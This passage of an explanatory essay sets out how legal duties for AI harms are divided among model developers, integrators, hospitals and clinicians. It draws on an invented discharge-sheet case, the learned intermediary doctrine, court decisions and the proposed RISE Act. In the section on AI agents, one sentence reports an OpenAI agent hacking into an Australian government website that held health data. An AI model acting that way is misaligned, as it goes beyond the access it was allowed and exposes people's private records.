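# Dividing safety duties between AI developers and the institutions that deploy their systems

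## Why can an AI harm fall outside both the developer's duties and the institution's?

Hospitals, schools, banks and public agencies increasingly use AI systems made by other companies, usually more than one. A *developer* trains a model and makes it available to others. This is often a *general-purpose model*, which can be used for many tasks and whose final use the developer does not decide. An *integrator* builds a product on the model and sells it to institutions. The *institutional deployer* is the organisation that buys the product and uses it on the people it serves.

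AI developers and the institutions that deploy their systems are subject to different bodies of law. A hospital's regulators understand hospitals and can inspect them, but they do not supervise the company that trained the model. The rules that do bind that company have little to do with how a ward treats its patients. This can leave a *regulatory gap*, a risk for which no law puts a duty on the party able to reduce it. Lawyers have dealt with similar problems for decades. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, an American drug maker meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber. Product liability law determines who is liable for a faulty part in a finished product, and health and school privacy statutes extend some of an institution's duties to its suppliers. How much of this law suits AI is still debated.

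### A discharge sheet with a missing warning

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts discharge instructions, the sheet that tells patients which medicines to take, what to avoid and when to come back. An integrator sells the tool and runs it on a developer's general-purpose model. Hospital staff test it on old cases before adopting it, and the drafts are good. Some months later the developer updates the model without announcing it, and the tool begins to leave out some warnings about drug interactions. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, is prescribed an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The draft lists both drugs correctly but omits the warning about combining them. A clinician reads and signs it, and the patient goes home. A week later the patient has a serious bleed.

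In this invented case, nobody behaved outrageously and everyone has a partial defence. The developer never offered its model for pharmacy work, and the integrator changed nothing. The hospital tested what it bought, and the clinician signed a page that contained only true statements.

### What each party knows and what it controls

The developer knows how its model tends to fail and decides when to change it, but does not know that a hospital ward relies on it for warfarin warnings. The integrator chose the model, wrote the instructions that turn it into a discharge tool, and could test it again after an update if it learned of one. The hospital knows its patients and routines, decides which wards use the tool and who signs the drafts, and can switch the tool off, but it cannot look inside the model or stop the update. The clinician sees one draft and one chart, and decides whether to sign.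 The patient controls almost nothing and may not know that software wrote the discharge sheet.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe the same chain for regulated firms in general in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, research that Microsoft funded. (They call the integrator the "deployer" and the institution the "user", whereas the EU's AI Act calls the institution the "deployer".) Integrators are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, they add, yet they customise the systems for the settings where harm occurs. They conclude that nobody in the chain has a complete picture, so a rule that puts the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it doesn't know about or control. They would still keep primary responsibility with the regulated institution, and add duties for companies further up the chain according to what each contributed, knew and could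 have prevented.

An institution may not know about a risk it has to manage because companies further up the chain withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. Those companies may also not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way two companies' components interact, and appear only once the institution uses the product. The discharge case could go wrong in this last way. The new version of the model writes shorter answers, which the developer considers an improvement, and the integrator has instructed it to write a concise sheet. Together, these could lead the model to omit something from the sheet, and neither company would find the omission by testing its own part.

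Real supply chains are longer than the one in the example. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Starting from 36 model providers, the researchers collected more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They caution that public documents omit private deals. An integrator's contract with a developer seldom becomes public, so an injured patient's lawyer may struggle to find out even which model wrote the sheet.

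### Who prevents, who pays and who can enforce

People arguing about responsibility for AI tend to conflate who must take a precaution, who pays after harm, and who can enforce either obligation. In the discharge case, these questions have different answers. The cheapest precaution may be a notice from the developer before the update, or a fresh test by the integrator after it. The hospital or its insurer is most likely to pay, since the patient knows the hospital and has a kind of claim that courts understand. The patient can sue, the hospital can invoke its contract with the integrator, and a privacy or device regulator can act within its own statute, but none of them has an obvious way to enforce an obligation against the developer.

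Even if the hospital compensates the patient in full, the regulatory gap remains as wide as before, because the company that could have prevented the injury loses nothing unless the hospital can recover the money from it.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to address harm in an AI supply chain. Recourse halts the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention reduces it before it occurs. In the example, the hospital could halt the harm by switching the tool off, or the developer could do so by restoring the old model. The most useful repair would be to phone every patient who went home since the update. Only the hospital could do this, because only it knows who they are, but it could not start until somebody told it about the update.

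### How the law assigns a duty

A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. *Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. To establish it, an injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the injury.

Whether a duty exists depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable, and that depends a good deal on how broadly the harm is described. A developer probably could not foresee that an update would drop warfarin warnings from one hospital's discharge sheets. It plainly could foresee that changing a model underneath working products will break some of them, and that some of those products are medical. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst for the view that people cannot foresee many AI errors, perhaps most, unless the system is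 explainable. That view is persuasive about the particular error but much less so about the general kind, and a court could choose either description.

Under *strict liability* for defective products, a company must pay for an injury caused by a defect in its product, even if it took every sensible precaution. The patient would no longer need to show what the developer should have foreseen, but would still need to identify a defect and persuade a court that a model is a product.

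Under regulation, a legislature or agency sets requirements, and officials can inspect, fine or forbid before anyone is harmed. Fines usually go to the state, so even fully successful enforcement may leave an injured patient with the same medical bills. Reed and colleagues distinguish rules that require a firm to achieve an outcome from rules that require it to use care and skill. European data protection law requires outcomes, at least on paper. The Dutch tax authority ran a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument. In practice, though, regulators are often more lenient with firms that follow official guidance, and Reed and colleagues think the resulting duty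 is closer to due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but some way short of absolute.

Even an absolute duty on the hospital would leave the developer's duties unchanged. Duties of care can also discourage monitoring. A firm that monitors its AI closely gathers evidence against itself, as Reed and colleagues point out, while a firm that barely monitors can plausibly plead ignorance. A hospital that audited every hundredth discharge sheet would catch the missing warnings sooner, but it would also have a dated record of when it learned of them.

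### A heart screening in Alabama

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court decision published on Justia, describes a real case similar to the invented one. Joshua Sampson, 29, wanted his heart checked after his father died of a congenital defect. A clinic tested him under licence from HeartWise, the company behind the screening programme. HeartWise's staff entered the clinic's measurements into its software, which generated a report marking his heart ultrasound as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner at the clinic told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an arrhythmia caused by a different congenital condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before the death, and that he did not believe HeartWise ever received the images.

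Sampson's widow sued. The court accepted that a mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, but it based HeartWise's duties on the licensing agreement, which required the company to supply the software, enter the data correctly and send back the report. Under the same agreement the clinic kept final authority over patient care, so interpreting scans and referring patients to specialists was the doctors' job. The widow had neither alleged nor shown that HeartWise mistyped the data or used inaccurate protocols. The failings she described came under Alabama's medical liability statute, which she conceded did not apply to HeartWise. Her negligence claim against the company failed.

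However, the court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over how it had represented its programme. It also revived, on procedural grounds, the negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, summarises the case as one in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That fairly describes part of the negligence ruling but omits the fraud claim. The patient in the discharge example might also have a stronger negligence claim than the HeartWise plaintiff, because they would allege that the software itself produced a bad draft, which is close to the sort of failing the court placed within HeartWise's responsibilities. The case gives no guidance on developers whose software reaches institutions through an integrator, because HeartWise supplied its own software.

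A supplier can also remain exposed to liability after a clinician's approval. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) describes a doctor who used an "approve all" function without scrolling to the relevant order. The patient went without continuous monitoring, suffered a permanent disability, settled with the hospital and then sued the developer of the records software. A district court ruled for the developer, partly because the software complied with government standards, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the ruling.

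### Which law reaches whom in the discharge example

Under US law several regimes apply to the hospital's tool at once.

| Party | Law that may bind it | What that law omits | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Consumer protection law; state AI statutes where they exist; perhaps product liability | Duties fitted to discharge instructions; usually, any duty to tell the hospital of an update | Federal and state officials; the patient, if a court accepts the claim |
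| Integrator | Its contract with the hospital; health privacy law; negligence and product liability; device regulation if the tool is a device | The accuracy of drafts, if the tool is not a device and the contract is silent | The hospital; regulators; the patient |
| Hospital | Licensing rules; negligence; health privacy law | Any power over the model, or a right to notice of changes | Regulators; the patient |
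| Clinician | Malpractice law; professional licensing | Causes of error that the clinician cannot see | Licensing board; the patient |

Oversight is weakest for the tool itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, but much of the AI in health care does not meet it. The MMA (2026), Minnesota's medical association, found no national policy for AI that is not a device. It judged the powers of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal health department's civil rights office too limited to ensure that companies develop such AI properly and institutions deploy it properly. A tool that drafts text for a clinician to sign may well fall into this gap. Even a law written for AI might not close it. Reed and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it and inform integrators,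 but the information is generic and need not anticipate any one institution's use.

### The standoff over AI agents

Everything so far assumes that a clinician reads and signs. An AI agent, which carries out a multi-step task by itself, may leave the clinician out. The user sets the goal, and the agent chooses how to reach it, can enlist other AI systems and acts directly on outside systems. In the discharge example, an agent might write the sheet, send it to the patient and book the follow-up before anyone checked its work. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, warns that an agent's wrong decision could cause significant harm before a clinician can intervene.

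At a New York conference in October 2026, Brian Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the developers of the most advanced models over "who's going to be responsible and control the agents" (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI, which brings together health systems and technology companies. He said that in most US states the care provider is liable when something goes wrong, with or without AI. Hospitals worry in particular that agents will act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. *What Should Health Care Do About AI's Lack of Guardrails?* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes a recent reason for that worry, an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government website containing health data.

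According to Anderson, hospitals carry the liability while control over agents is still in dispute. Tanner quotes nobody from the developers, and they may have better reasons for resisting than this account suggests. For example, a developer could fairly object that it has no say in which high-risk tasks a hospital gives to an agent.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, argues that accountability should rest with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the AMA has set out distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and health care organisations. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that it also criticises vendors' indemnity clauses, contract terms by which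 one party agrees to cover the other's losses from claims. In November, Bettelheim reported, the AMA went further and called for laws that would shield physicians who use AI products as intended and require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Where an organisation requires its doctors to use a product, the AMA wants that organisation to answer for the resulting errors. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring.

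Each group would place the main responsibility on someone else, but that alone does not make any of them wrong. The physicians' case is strongest when an employer requires them to use the tool and they cannot check its inputs. It is weaker in the discharge example, because the warfarin interaction is textbook knowledge and both drugs were on the page.

Anderson did say that Utah was considering shared liability and that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, had obtained malpractice insurance. He took this as a sign that more technology companies would accept some liability, especially for semi-autonomous uses. But Doctronic's name is on the service, and a developer two contracts away from the patient has less reason to buy such insurance.

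## How does the learned intermediary doctrine divide the duty to warn, and does it fit AI?

In American law, a manufacturer must ordinarily warn the people it expects to use its product. The learned intermediary doctrine, which courts have developed over about sixty years, makes an exception for prescription drugs and many medical devices. It protects a manufacturer that has adequately warned the physician, even if the physician never passes the warning on. The discharge tool in the invented case also reaches patients through a clinician, so the companies behind it would benefit from the same protection.

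### How the rule began

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit that later courts usually date to 1966. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a brand of chloroquine, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her sight. The first journal article describing this side effect appeared in October 1959, nearly a year after she started. Sterling Drug added the risk to its "product card" for doctors in 1960 but did not write to all doctors about it until January 1963, too late to help her.

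Sterling Drug argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that would affect only a few unusually sensitive people. Courts had accepted that argument for goods sold over the counter, partly because a label about an allergy is useless to a buyer who doesn't know they have it. The Eighth Circuit rejected it for a prescription drug, because a doctor who knows which symptoms to look for can often prevent the injury. The learned intermediary therefore first appeared in the law as a reason to hold a company liable. The court added that if Sterling Drug had not made reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, it was liable regardless of what the doctors had done or failed to do. The jury could also consider that doctors did not regularly consult product cards and might not notice a change in one.

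In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (5th Cir. 1974), Judge Wisdom gave what became the standard justification for the doctrine. Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently. The prescriber weighs a drug's dangers against a particular patient's needs and makes "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative".

In the late 1990s the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that restates the common law, put the rule into section 6(d) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under that section, a drug or device is not reasonably safe unless its maker gives reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks to the health care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". If the maker knows, or has reason to know, that no provider will be in that position, it must warn the patient.

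The rule therefore depends on a prescriber who understands the risk, judges independently whether the patient should take it, and discusses it with the patient. When one of these conditions is not met, courts have sometimes required the manufacturer to warn patients directly.

### Vaccination queues, television advertisements and West Virginia

Wyeth lost the *Reyes* case. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of live polio vaccine. No doctor was present. Two weeks later she developed polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. Wyeth had packed a leaflet about the risk with every vial, and the nurse had read it, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on. Judge Wisdom followed *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), another polio vaccine case. The LSU Law Center's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary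 Defense* says the *Davis* rule requires the manufacturer to warn the consumer or adequately arrange for someone else to do so.

Wyeth argued that it had not known how the clinic would dispense the vaccine. The court held that a drug company must know the common practices of its own industry, and Wyeth's own expert had testified that most people received this vaccine at mass sessions or county clinics. An integrator is in a similar position if it has reason to know that clinicians approve its drafts in batches, as the doctor with the "approve all" button did. A clinician's signature on a draft approved that way would not show that anyone had exercised the judgment the rule depends on.

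Advertising is a more contested exception. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (O'Hern, 1999), the plaintiffs alleged that Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive implanted under the skin of the arm, on television and in women's magazines without mentioning side effects or the pain and scarring of removal. The New Jersey Supreme Court had to assume at that stage that this was true. The majority held that a company which markets a drug directly to patients must also give them proper warnings. Warnings that comply with FDA rules are presumed adequate, but a patient can try to rebut that presumption. The doctor's involvement does not automatically free the company from liability, and a jury can divide the blame between them. O'Hern thought that advertising undercut most of the reasons for the doctrine, since a company that spends heavily on advertising to patients can hardly claim it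 has no way to reach them.

Two justices dissented, arguing that New Jersey's legislature had already adopted the doctrine by statute. According to the Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule*, no other state followed *Perez* until 2007. That year, the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia declined to adopt the doctrine at all in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (2007), which Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Janssen brought after a patient's estate sued them. The Federalist Society's article criticizes the judges for relying on the advertising argument in a case that involved no advertising. Justice Starcher (2007), concurring in *Karl*, called the doctrine "bad public policy".

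West Virginia's rejection of the doctrine lasted nine years. The Washington Legal Foundation's *West Virginia Legislatively Recognizes the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) describes the statute that effectively overruled *Karl* and counts West Virginia as the 38th state to adopt the doctrine. Under the West Virginia Code's *Adequate Pharmaceutical Warnings* (2022), an injured patient must now prove, among other things, that the manufacturer unreasonably failed to warn providers who could have reduced the risk. *Karl* can therefore still supply arguments about AI, but patients can no longer rely on it as precedent.

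### Would the warning have changed anything?

A patient who shows that a company failed to warn the doctor must still show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Justice Groban (2024) set out how a patient in California can do this. Michelle Himes had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. She said her doctors had warned her only of short-term memory loss, and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and memory loss. Her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning. Somatics, which made the device, argued that this testimony defeated her claim.

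The California Supreme Court disagreed. A patient can succeed by showing that the doctor would have told them about the stronger warning and that a prudent person in their position would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor still recommended it. The patient's own statements in hindsight do not settle the question. Boranian, writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, complains that plaintiffs are already trying to stretch the ruling.

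Himes also argued that a company that fails to warn the doctor must warn the patient directly. The court rejected this argument. The company's duty is still to warn the doctor, and the patient can sue if the company breaches it. Groban wrote that the doctrine determines who must receive the warning and does not make the company immune from its general duty of care.

The court did not resolve Somatics's argument that the causal chain was broken because the doctor had never read anything the company sent him. The question matters for software because a clinician who signs discharge sheets has probably never opened a model developer's documentation either. In *Reyes* the court, applying Texas law, presumed that a user would have read and heeded a proper warning unless the manufacturer could prove otherwise. In a state without such a presumption, a developer might benefit if nobody reads what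 it publishes.

### Does the hospital need its own warning?

*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Justice Owens, 2017) concerns the institution that buys the product, a party the classic cases don't address. Fred Taylor had prostate surgery at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State in 2008. His surgeon was using the da Vinci robot, which Harrison had bought, without a supervising expert for the first time. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor's index was 39, he had had three such operations, and the surgeon did not tilt him because of his weight. The operation tore his rectal wall, and he died about four years later.

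The surgeon and the hospital settled. A jury then found that Intuitive Surgical had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. The Washington Supreme Court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that the company also had to warn the hospital. Justice Owens reasoned that a doctor is an intermediary between the manufacturer and the patient, but nobody expects a doctor to relay the manufacturer's warnings to the hospital. The hospital has its own duty to patients, and it decides which surgeons may use the machine and after how much practice. Harrison had required two supervised operations, while another hospital in the state required four. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs an aircraft's manual just as its pilots do. The court also held that strict liability applied to the adequacy of the warnings.

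Washington's hospital association had filed a brief supporting the manufacturer, arguing that a hospital is not best placed to decide which procedure a patient should have. Hospitals may also have seen that a warning in their own files could become evidence against them. Eric Miller, then a Seattle appellate lawyer and now a federal judge, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the state's law in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (2017). His objection has some force, since the surgeon had the warnings and went ahead anyway. A new jury would have to decide whether a better-informed hospital would have stopped him, and the court accepted that the jury could also consider whether the surgeon's own negligence cut off the manufacturer's liability.

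*Taylor* rests on the wording of a Washington statute that requires warnings "with the product", so courts elsewhere may decline to follow it. But its reasoning suits AI better than the reasoning in the older cases. A clinician can correct one discharge sheet, but the hospital can restrict or withdraw the tool, so it needs to know what has gone wrong. A commentary on JD Supra, a site where lawyers publish legal analysis, suggests that the ruling might apply to any manufacturer that sells through intermediaries.

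In the discharge example, however, the hospital bought its tool from the integrator, so under *Taylor* the integrator would have to warn the hospital. The developer's customer is the integrator, and courts have worked out the duties between companies in that relationship mostly in cases about chemicals and raw materials.

### Warning a buyer outside medicine

Under section 388 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the general rule on suppliers, a supplier can sometimes rely on its customer to pass on a warning. For example, a company that delivers a solvent by tanker cannot label the cans its customer will fill. Under the *bulk supplier* rule, it can usually meet its duty by warning the customer, or by selling to one that already understands the danger.

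The *sophisticated user* rule is about what the user already knows. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer of air-conditioning equipment did not have to warn a certified technician that heated refrigerant can give off toxic gas, because people with his training should know this. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about raw asbestos, the same court combined the two ideas into the *sophisticated intermediary* rule. The supplier must either warn its immediate buyer or know that the buyer is, or should be, aware of the specific danger. It must also reasonably rely on the buyer to warn people further down the chain. The supplier has to prove all this, and the supplier in *Webb* failed to do so.

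These rules are stricter than the learned intermediary doctrine. A drug company that has warned the doctor need not ask whether that doctor is likely to tell the patient, but an asbestos supplier must have good reason to trust its buyer. Under these rules, an AI developer would have to show that the integrator knew, or should have known, about the specific danger, and not only that language models make mistakes. That is very hard to prove after a silent update.

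| Rule | Whom the maker must warn | When the maker may rely on that party | Closest match in the discharge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned intermediary | The prescriber | The prescriber is in a position to reduce the risk | Integrator warns clinician |
| *Taylor* (Washington only) | The hospital that buys the product, as well as the doctor | A warning to the doctor does not excuse the maker | Integrator warns hospital |
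| Sophisticated user | Nobody, about dangers that trained users should know | The user's training covers the danger | Clinician already knows that warfarin and the antibiotic interact |
| Bulk supplier or sophisticated intermediary | The immediate buyer | The buyer knows the specific danger and is likely to pass the warning on | Developer warns integrator |

### AI behind a clinician

In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon (2026) distinguish AI that assists a clinician from AI that advises patients directly. They think the doctrine may still protect a developer whose system flags drug interactions or suggests doses inside the hospital's records software, since a physician makes the decision before anything reaches the patient. They note that the FDA's guidance on such software also assumes supervised clinical work. But they cite doubts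 about whether a physician can act as an intermediary for a system whose reasoning she cannot follow.

Opacity alone is a weak objection to applying the doctrine to AI, because doctors sensibly prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how the drugs work. Doctors rely on trial results, a list of side effects and signs to watch for, and the drug stays the same from month to month. A language model's mistakes, however, depend on the particular input, and a new version may make different ones. The Eighth Circuit expected a warning to describe the symptoms of harm so that the doctor could look out for them, but a sentence missing from a fluent discharge sheet gives the doctor no such sign.

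*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), an article on liability for misdiagnosis by generative AI, argues that the doctrine assumes clinicians are good at checking. When a model invents a plausible chain of evidence, a clinician under normal working conditions is less able than the developer to catch it. *Beyond Automation* (2026) treats the doctrine as a useful analogy that becomes strained when clinicians cannot realistically verify a system, or when oversight depends on arrangements outside their control. How often clinicians catch such errors is an empirical question, and it matters legally because under section 6(d) a clinician who cannot detect a fault may not be "in a position to reduce" the risk.

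The objection is stronger for some tools than for others. If a system suggests a dose and shows the kidney test it used, a doctor can check the suggestion in seconds. A summary of four hundred pages of records is much harder to check without reading them, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. Whether the doctrine fits clinical AI therefore seems to depend on the tool, and a court could reasonably apply it to the dosing tool but not to the summary.

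### AI that advises patients directly

Etkin and Joralemon conclude that the doctrine loses its basis where no clinician stands between the AI and the patient. The manufacturer then owes its duty to warn directly to the patient, as in the vaccine cases. It remains unsettled whether the patient's claim would be in strict liability or negligence.

Many people are in this position. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults that Etkin and Joralemon cite, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medicines because of its answers. A 2026 poll found that about one adult in three had consulted a chatbot about health in the past year. Etkin and Joralemon also cite a study in which ChatGPT identified no problem with combining Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, which can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. That study is from 2024, and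 current models are much better, so its error rate is a poor guide to the advice patients get now.

Developers usually add a notice that their health tools are not for diagnosis or treatment, but Lanphear, a product liability defence lawyer at Reed Smith, doubts that this will be enough. Patients will argue that a tool which reads their medical records and suggests whether they need urgent care encourages the reliance that the notice forbids. *Reyes* gives them some support by analogy. Anita Reyes's mother had signed a form releasing the state from liability, but the form didn't mention any danger, and Judge Wisdom held that people can't accept a risk they don't know about.

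Etkin and Joralemon think that direct advice could also create new duties for doctors. Doctors already have to ask patients what medicines and supplements they take, but that can miss a patient who has stopped a prescribed drug because a chatbot suggested it, or who is considering a new one. Etkin and Joralemon therefore recommend asking every patient about AI advice, and predict that failing to ask could become malpractice. Patients rarely volunteer such information. Studies suggest that they tell their doctors about herbal and similar remedies only about a third of the time. The forecast is plausible, but Etkin and Joralemon cite no court that has imposed such a duty. If one did, clinicians would have to guard against errors in a product that neither they nor their hospital had chosen.

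Some systems fall between the two categories. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI moving from advising on prescriptions to issuing them, and points to a federal bill, H.R. 238, and to Utah's pilot of automated renewals. *A New Intermediary* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, suggests that drug makers might one day treat an AI system that replaces the doctor as the learned intermediary. This would preserve the drug maker's defence but disadvantage the patient. The doctrine is tolerable because a patient whose doctor withholds a warning can sue the doctor. If software replaces the doctor, the patient needs a similar claim against whoever runs the software, which the drug maker's defence does not provide.

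### The discharge sheet after the update

Suppose both companies gave sensible warnings when the hospital bought the discharge tool. The developer warned in its documentation that the model's answers could be incomplete. The integrator told the hospital that drafts might omit drug interactions and that a clinician must check every draft. Then the developer changed the model, and omissions that had been rare became common.

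The companies would argue that the original warnings still covered what happened, and literally they did, because they listed incomplete drafts as a risk. But clinicians decide how closely to check partly from experience, and after months of good drafts they had come to think a quick look was enough. An accurate warning about what can go wrong may still be inadequate if the company knows, or should know, that it now goes wrong far more often. *Cornish* helps the patient because the Eighth Circuit let a jury decide whether a company that had already revised its product card had warned doctors clearly and early enough.

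The patient would also have to show that the companies knew or should have known of the problem. Under California law, as Groban explains it, negligence depends on what a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known and warned about, while strict liability requires only that the risk was knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. In the discharge case, the developer knew nothing about the warfarin warnings, and the integrator had no reason to repeat its tests because it was unaware of the update. The patient therefore has a better claim in strict liability, although a developer would reply that no one can test a general-purpose model for every use its customers make of it.

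Manufacturers also need not warn doctors about risks that the medical profession already knows, such as the danger of combining some antibiotics with warfarin. This defence does not cover the change in the tool, because nobody at the hospital knew that it had stopped mentioning the interaction.

Causation may be the easiest part of the case if the patient relies on *Taylor*. A hospital that learned its discharge tool was dropping safety warnings would almost certainly have suspended it, whereas it is hard to say whether one busy clinician would have read a notice about a model update and then checked this sheet more carefully. The case is weakest further up the supply chain, because the integrator can hardly warn the hospital about an update it has not heard of, and none of these rules clearly obliges a developer to announce every change before it has reason to suspect danger.

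The patient could also claim under product liability law that the tool's design was defective, for instance because the instruction to be concise allowed it to leave out safety information. The learned intermediary doctrine is not a defense to that claim because it governs warnings.

### From a warning rule to an immunity

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, S. 2081, would turn something like the learned intermediary idea into immunity for developers that publish documentation. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It had not become law by its stated effective date, 1 December 2025, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

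To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. One is a *model card*, which covers training data sources, test methods and results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The other is a *model specification*, which contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including its hidden system prompt and the guidance for human raters during training. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.

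In return, the developer would be immune from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional uses the product to serve a client, and this immunity would override state law. It would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional services, so it would not protect the developer of a chatbot that advises patients directly. It probably would not cover an agent that sends discharge instructions before a clinician has seen them either, because the bill defines a professional as someone who exercises independent judgment when using such tools.

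The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), argues that differing state liability rules expose developers to lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that this discourages investment in professional AI. Lummis says the bill does not grant blanket immunity, because it requires developers to disclose how their systems work so that professionals can choose and use them sensibly. The disclosure rules are the best part of the bill. Few hospitals now see the system prompts of the tools they use, and a clinician who knew that the discharge tool had instructions to be concise would have some reason to look for omissions.

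The RISE Act would give the developer too much protection in exchange. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a company that has warned the doctor can still face a claim for defective design. The Act would bar that claim as well if the defect appeared as an error in the output. Because the Act excludes only recklessness and worse, a developer that negligently skipped its safety tests could keep its immunity if its documents were in order. And because the bill applies to "any claim arising under State law" against an immune developer for such an error, a court might also stop a hospital from recovering its losses from the developer.

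Physicians' groups want nearly the opposite. Bettelheim reported that the American Medical Association wants the legal shield to protect doctors who use AI products as intended. The two articles that cast doubt on clinicians' ability to check AI also bear on the bill, though neither is about it. Knowing from a model card that an error can happen does not make clinicians the right people to pay for it if they cannot detect it at the bedside.

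The bill gives a developer 30 days after deploying a new version, or after discovering a new and material failure mode, to revise its documents. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only for harm that occurs after the deadline and that the missing revision caused. The bill's definition of a developer includes a company that modifies a product or sells it under its own name, so the integrator in the discharge case could claim the immunity too.

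If the patient's bleed came 20 days after the update, the developer would apparently keep its immunity even if it had revised nothing, as long as it had met the other conditions and had not been reckless. If the bleed came on day 45, the patient would have to prove that a revised document would have prevented it. That would be difficult because the bill does not require the developer to send the revision to anyone, so the hospital would have to monitor the web page of a company with which it has no contract.

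## Can professionals and institutions check AI output as the law assumes?

The learned intermediary doctrine, the RISE Act and malpractice law all rely on clinicians to notice when a product has gone wrong. Hospital law also relies on the institution to choose its equipment carefully and keep it safe. Researchers have run many experiments on whether clinicians notice AI errors, and surveys have measured how many American hospitals test the AI they use.

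### The clinician's standard of care

American malpractice law requires a physician to give the care that a competent physician in the same specialty would give with the resources available. Expert witnesses tell the jury what that care is. A physician who gives the standard treatment will rarely be liable, even if an AI system recommended something else that would have worked better, but one who departs from it on the AI's advice and harms the patient probably will be. For now, physicians face the least legal risk when they use AI to confirm treatment they already planned, though that may change as AI advice becomes part of ordinary practice.

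This does little to help the clinician in the discharge example. An expert would testify that competent physicians warn patients about the warfarin interaction, but it is less clear how closely a competent physician reads an AI draft before signing it. If the standard follows what physicians actually do, and most skim AI drafts, skimming could become acceptable care.

English law has a partial safeguard. Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) made clear that the practice must also have a logical basis, so a judge could reject a habit of signing unread drafts however common it was. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that doctors should have a duty to use or follow a system only when an institution has endorsed it and they have enough information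 to judge its output in context, not merely because it performs better on average. This would move part of the burden of justification onto those who design, approve and endorse the system, although clinicians would remain legally accountable.

Berz also argues that courts may draw inferences against a party that failed to keep or disclose information it controlled. A developer that could not show what its update changed would then gain nothing from the gap in its records, at least if the patient managed to sue it.

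### The hospital's own duties

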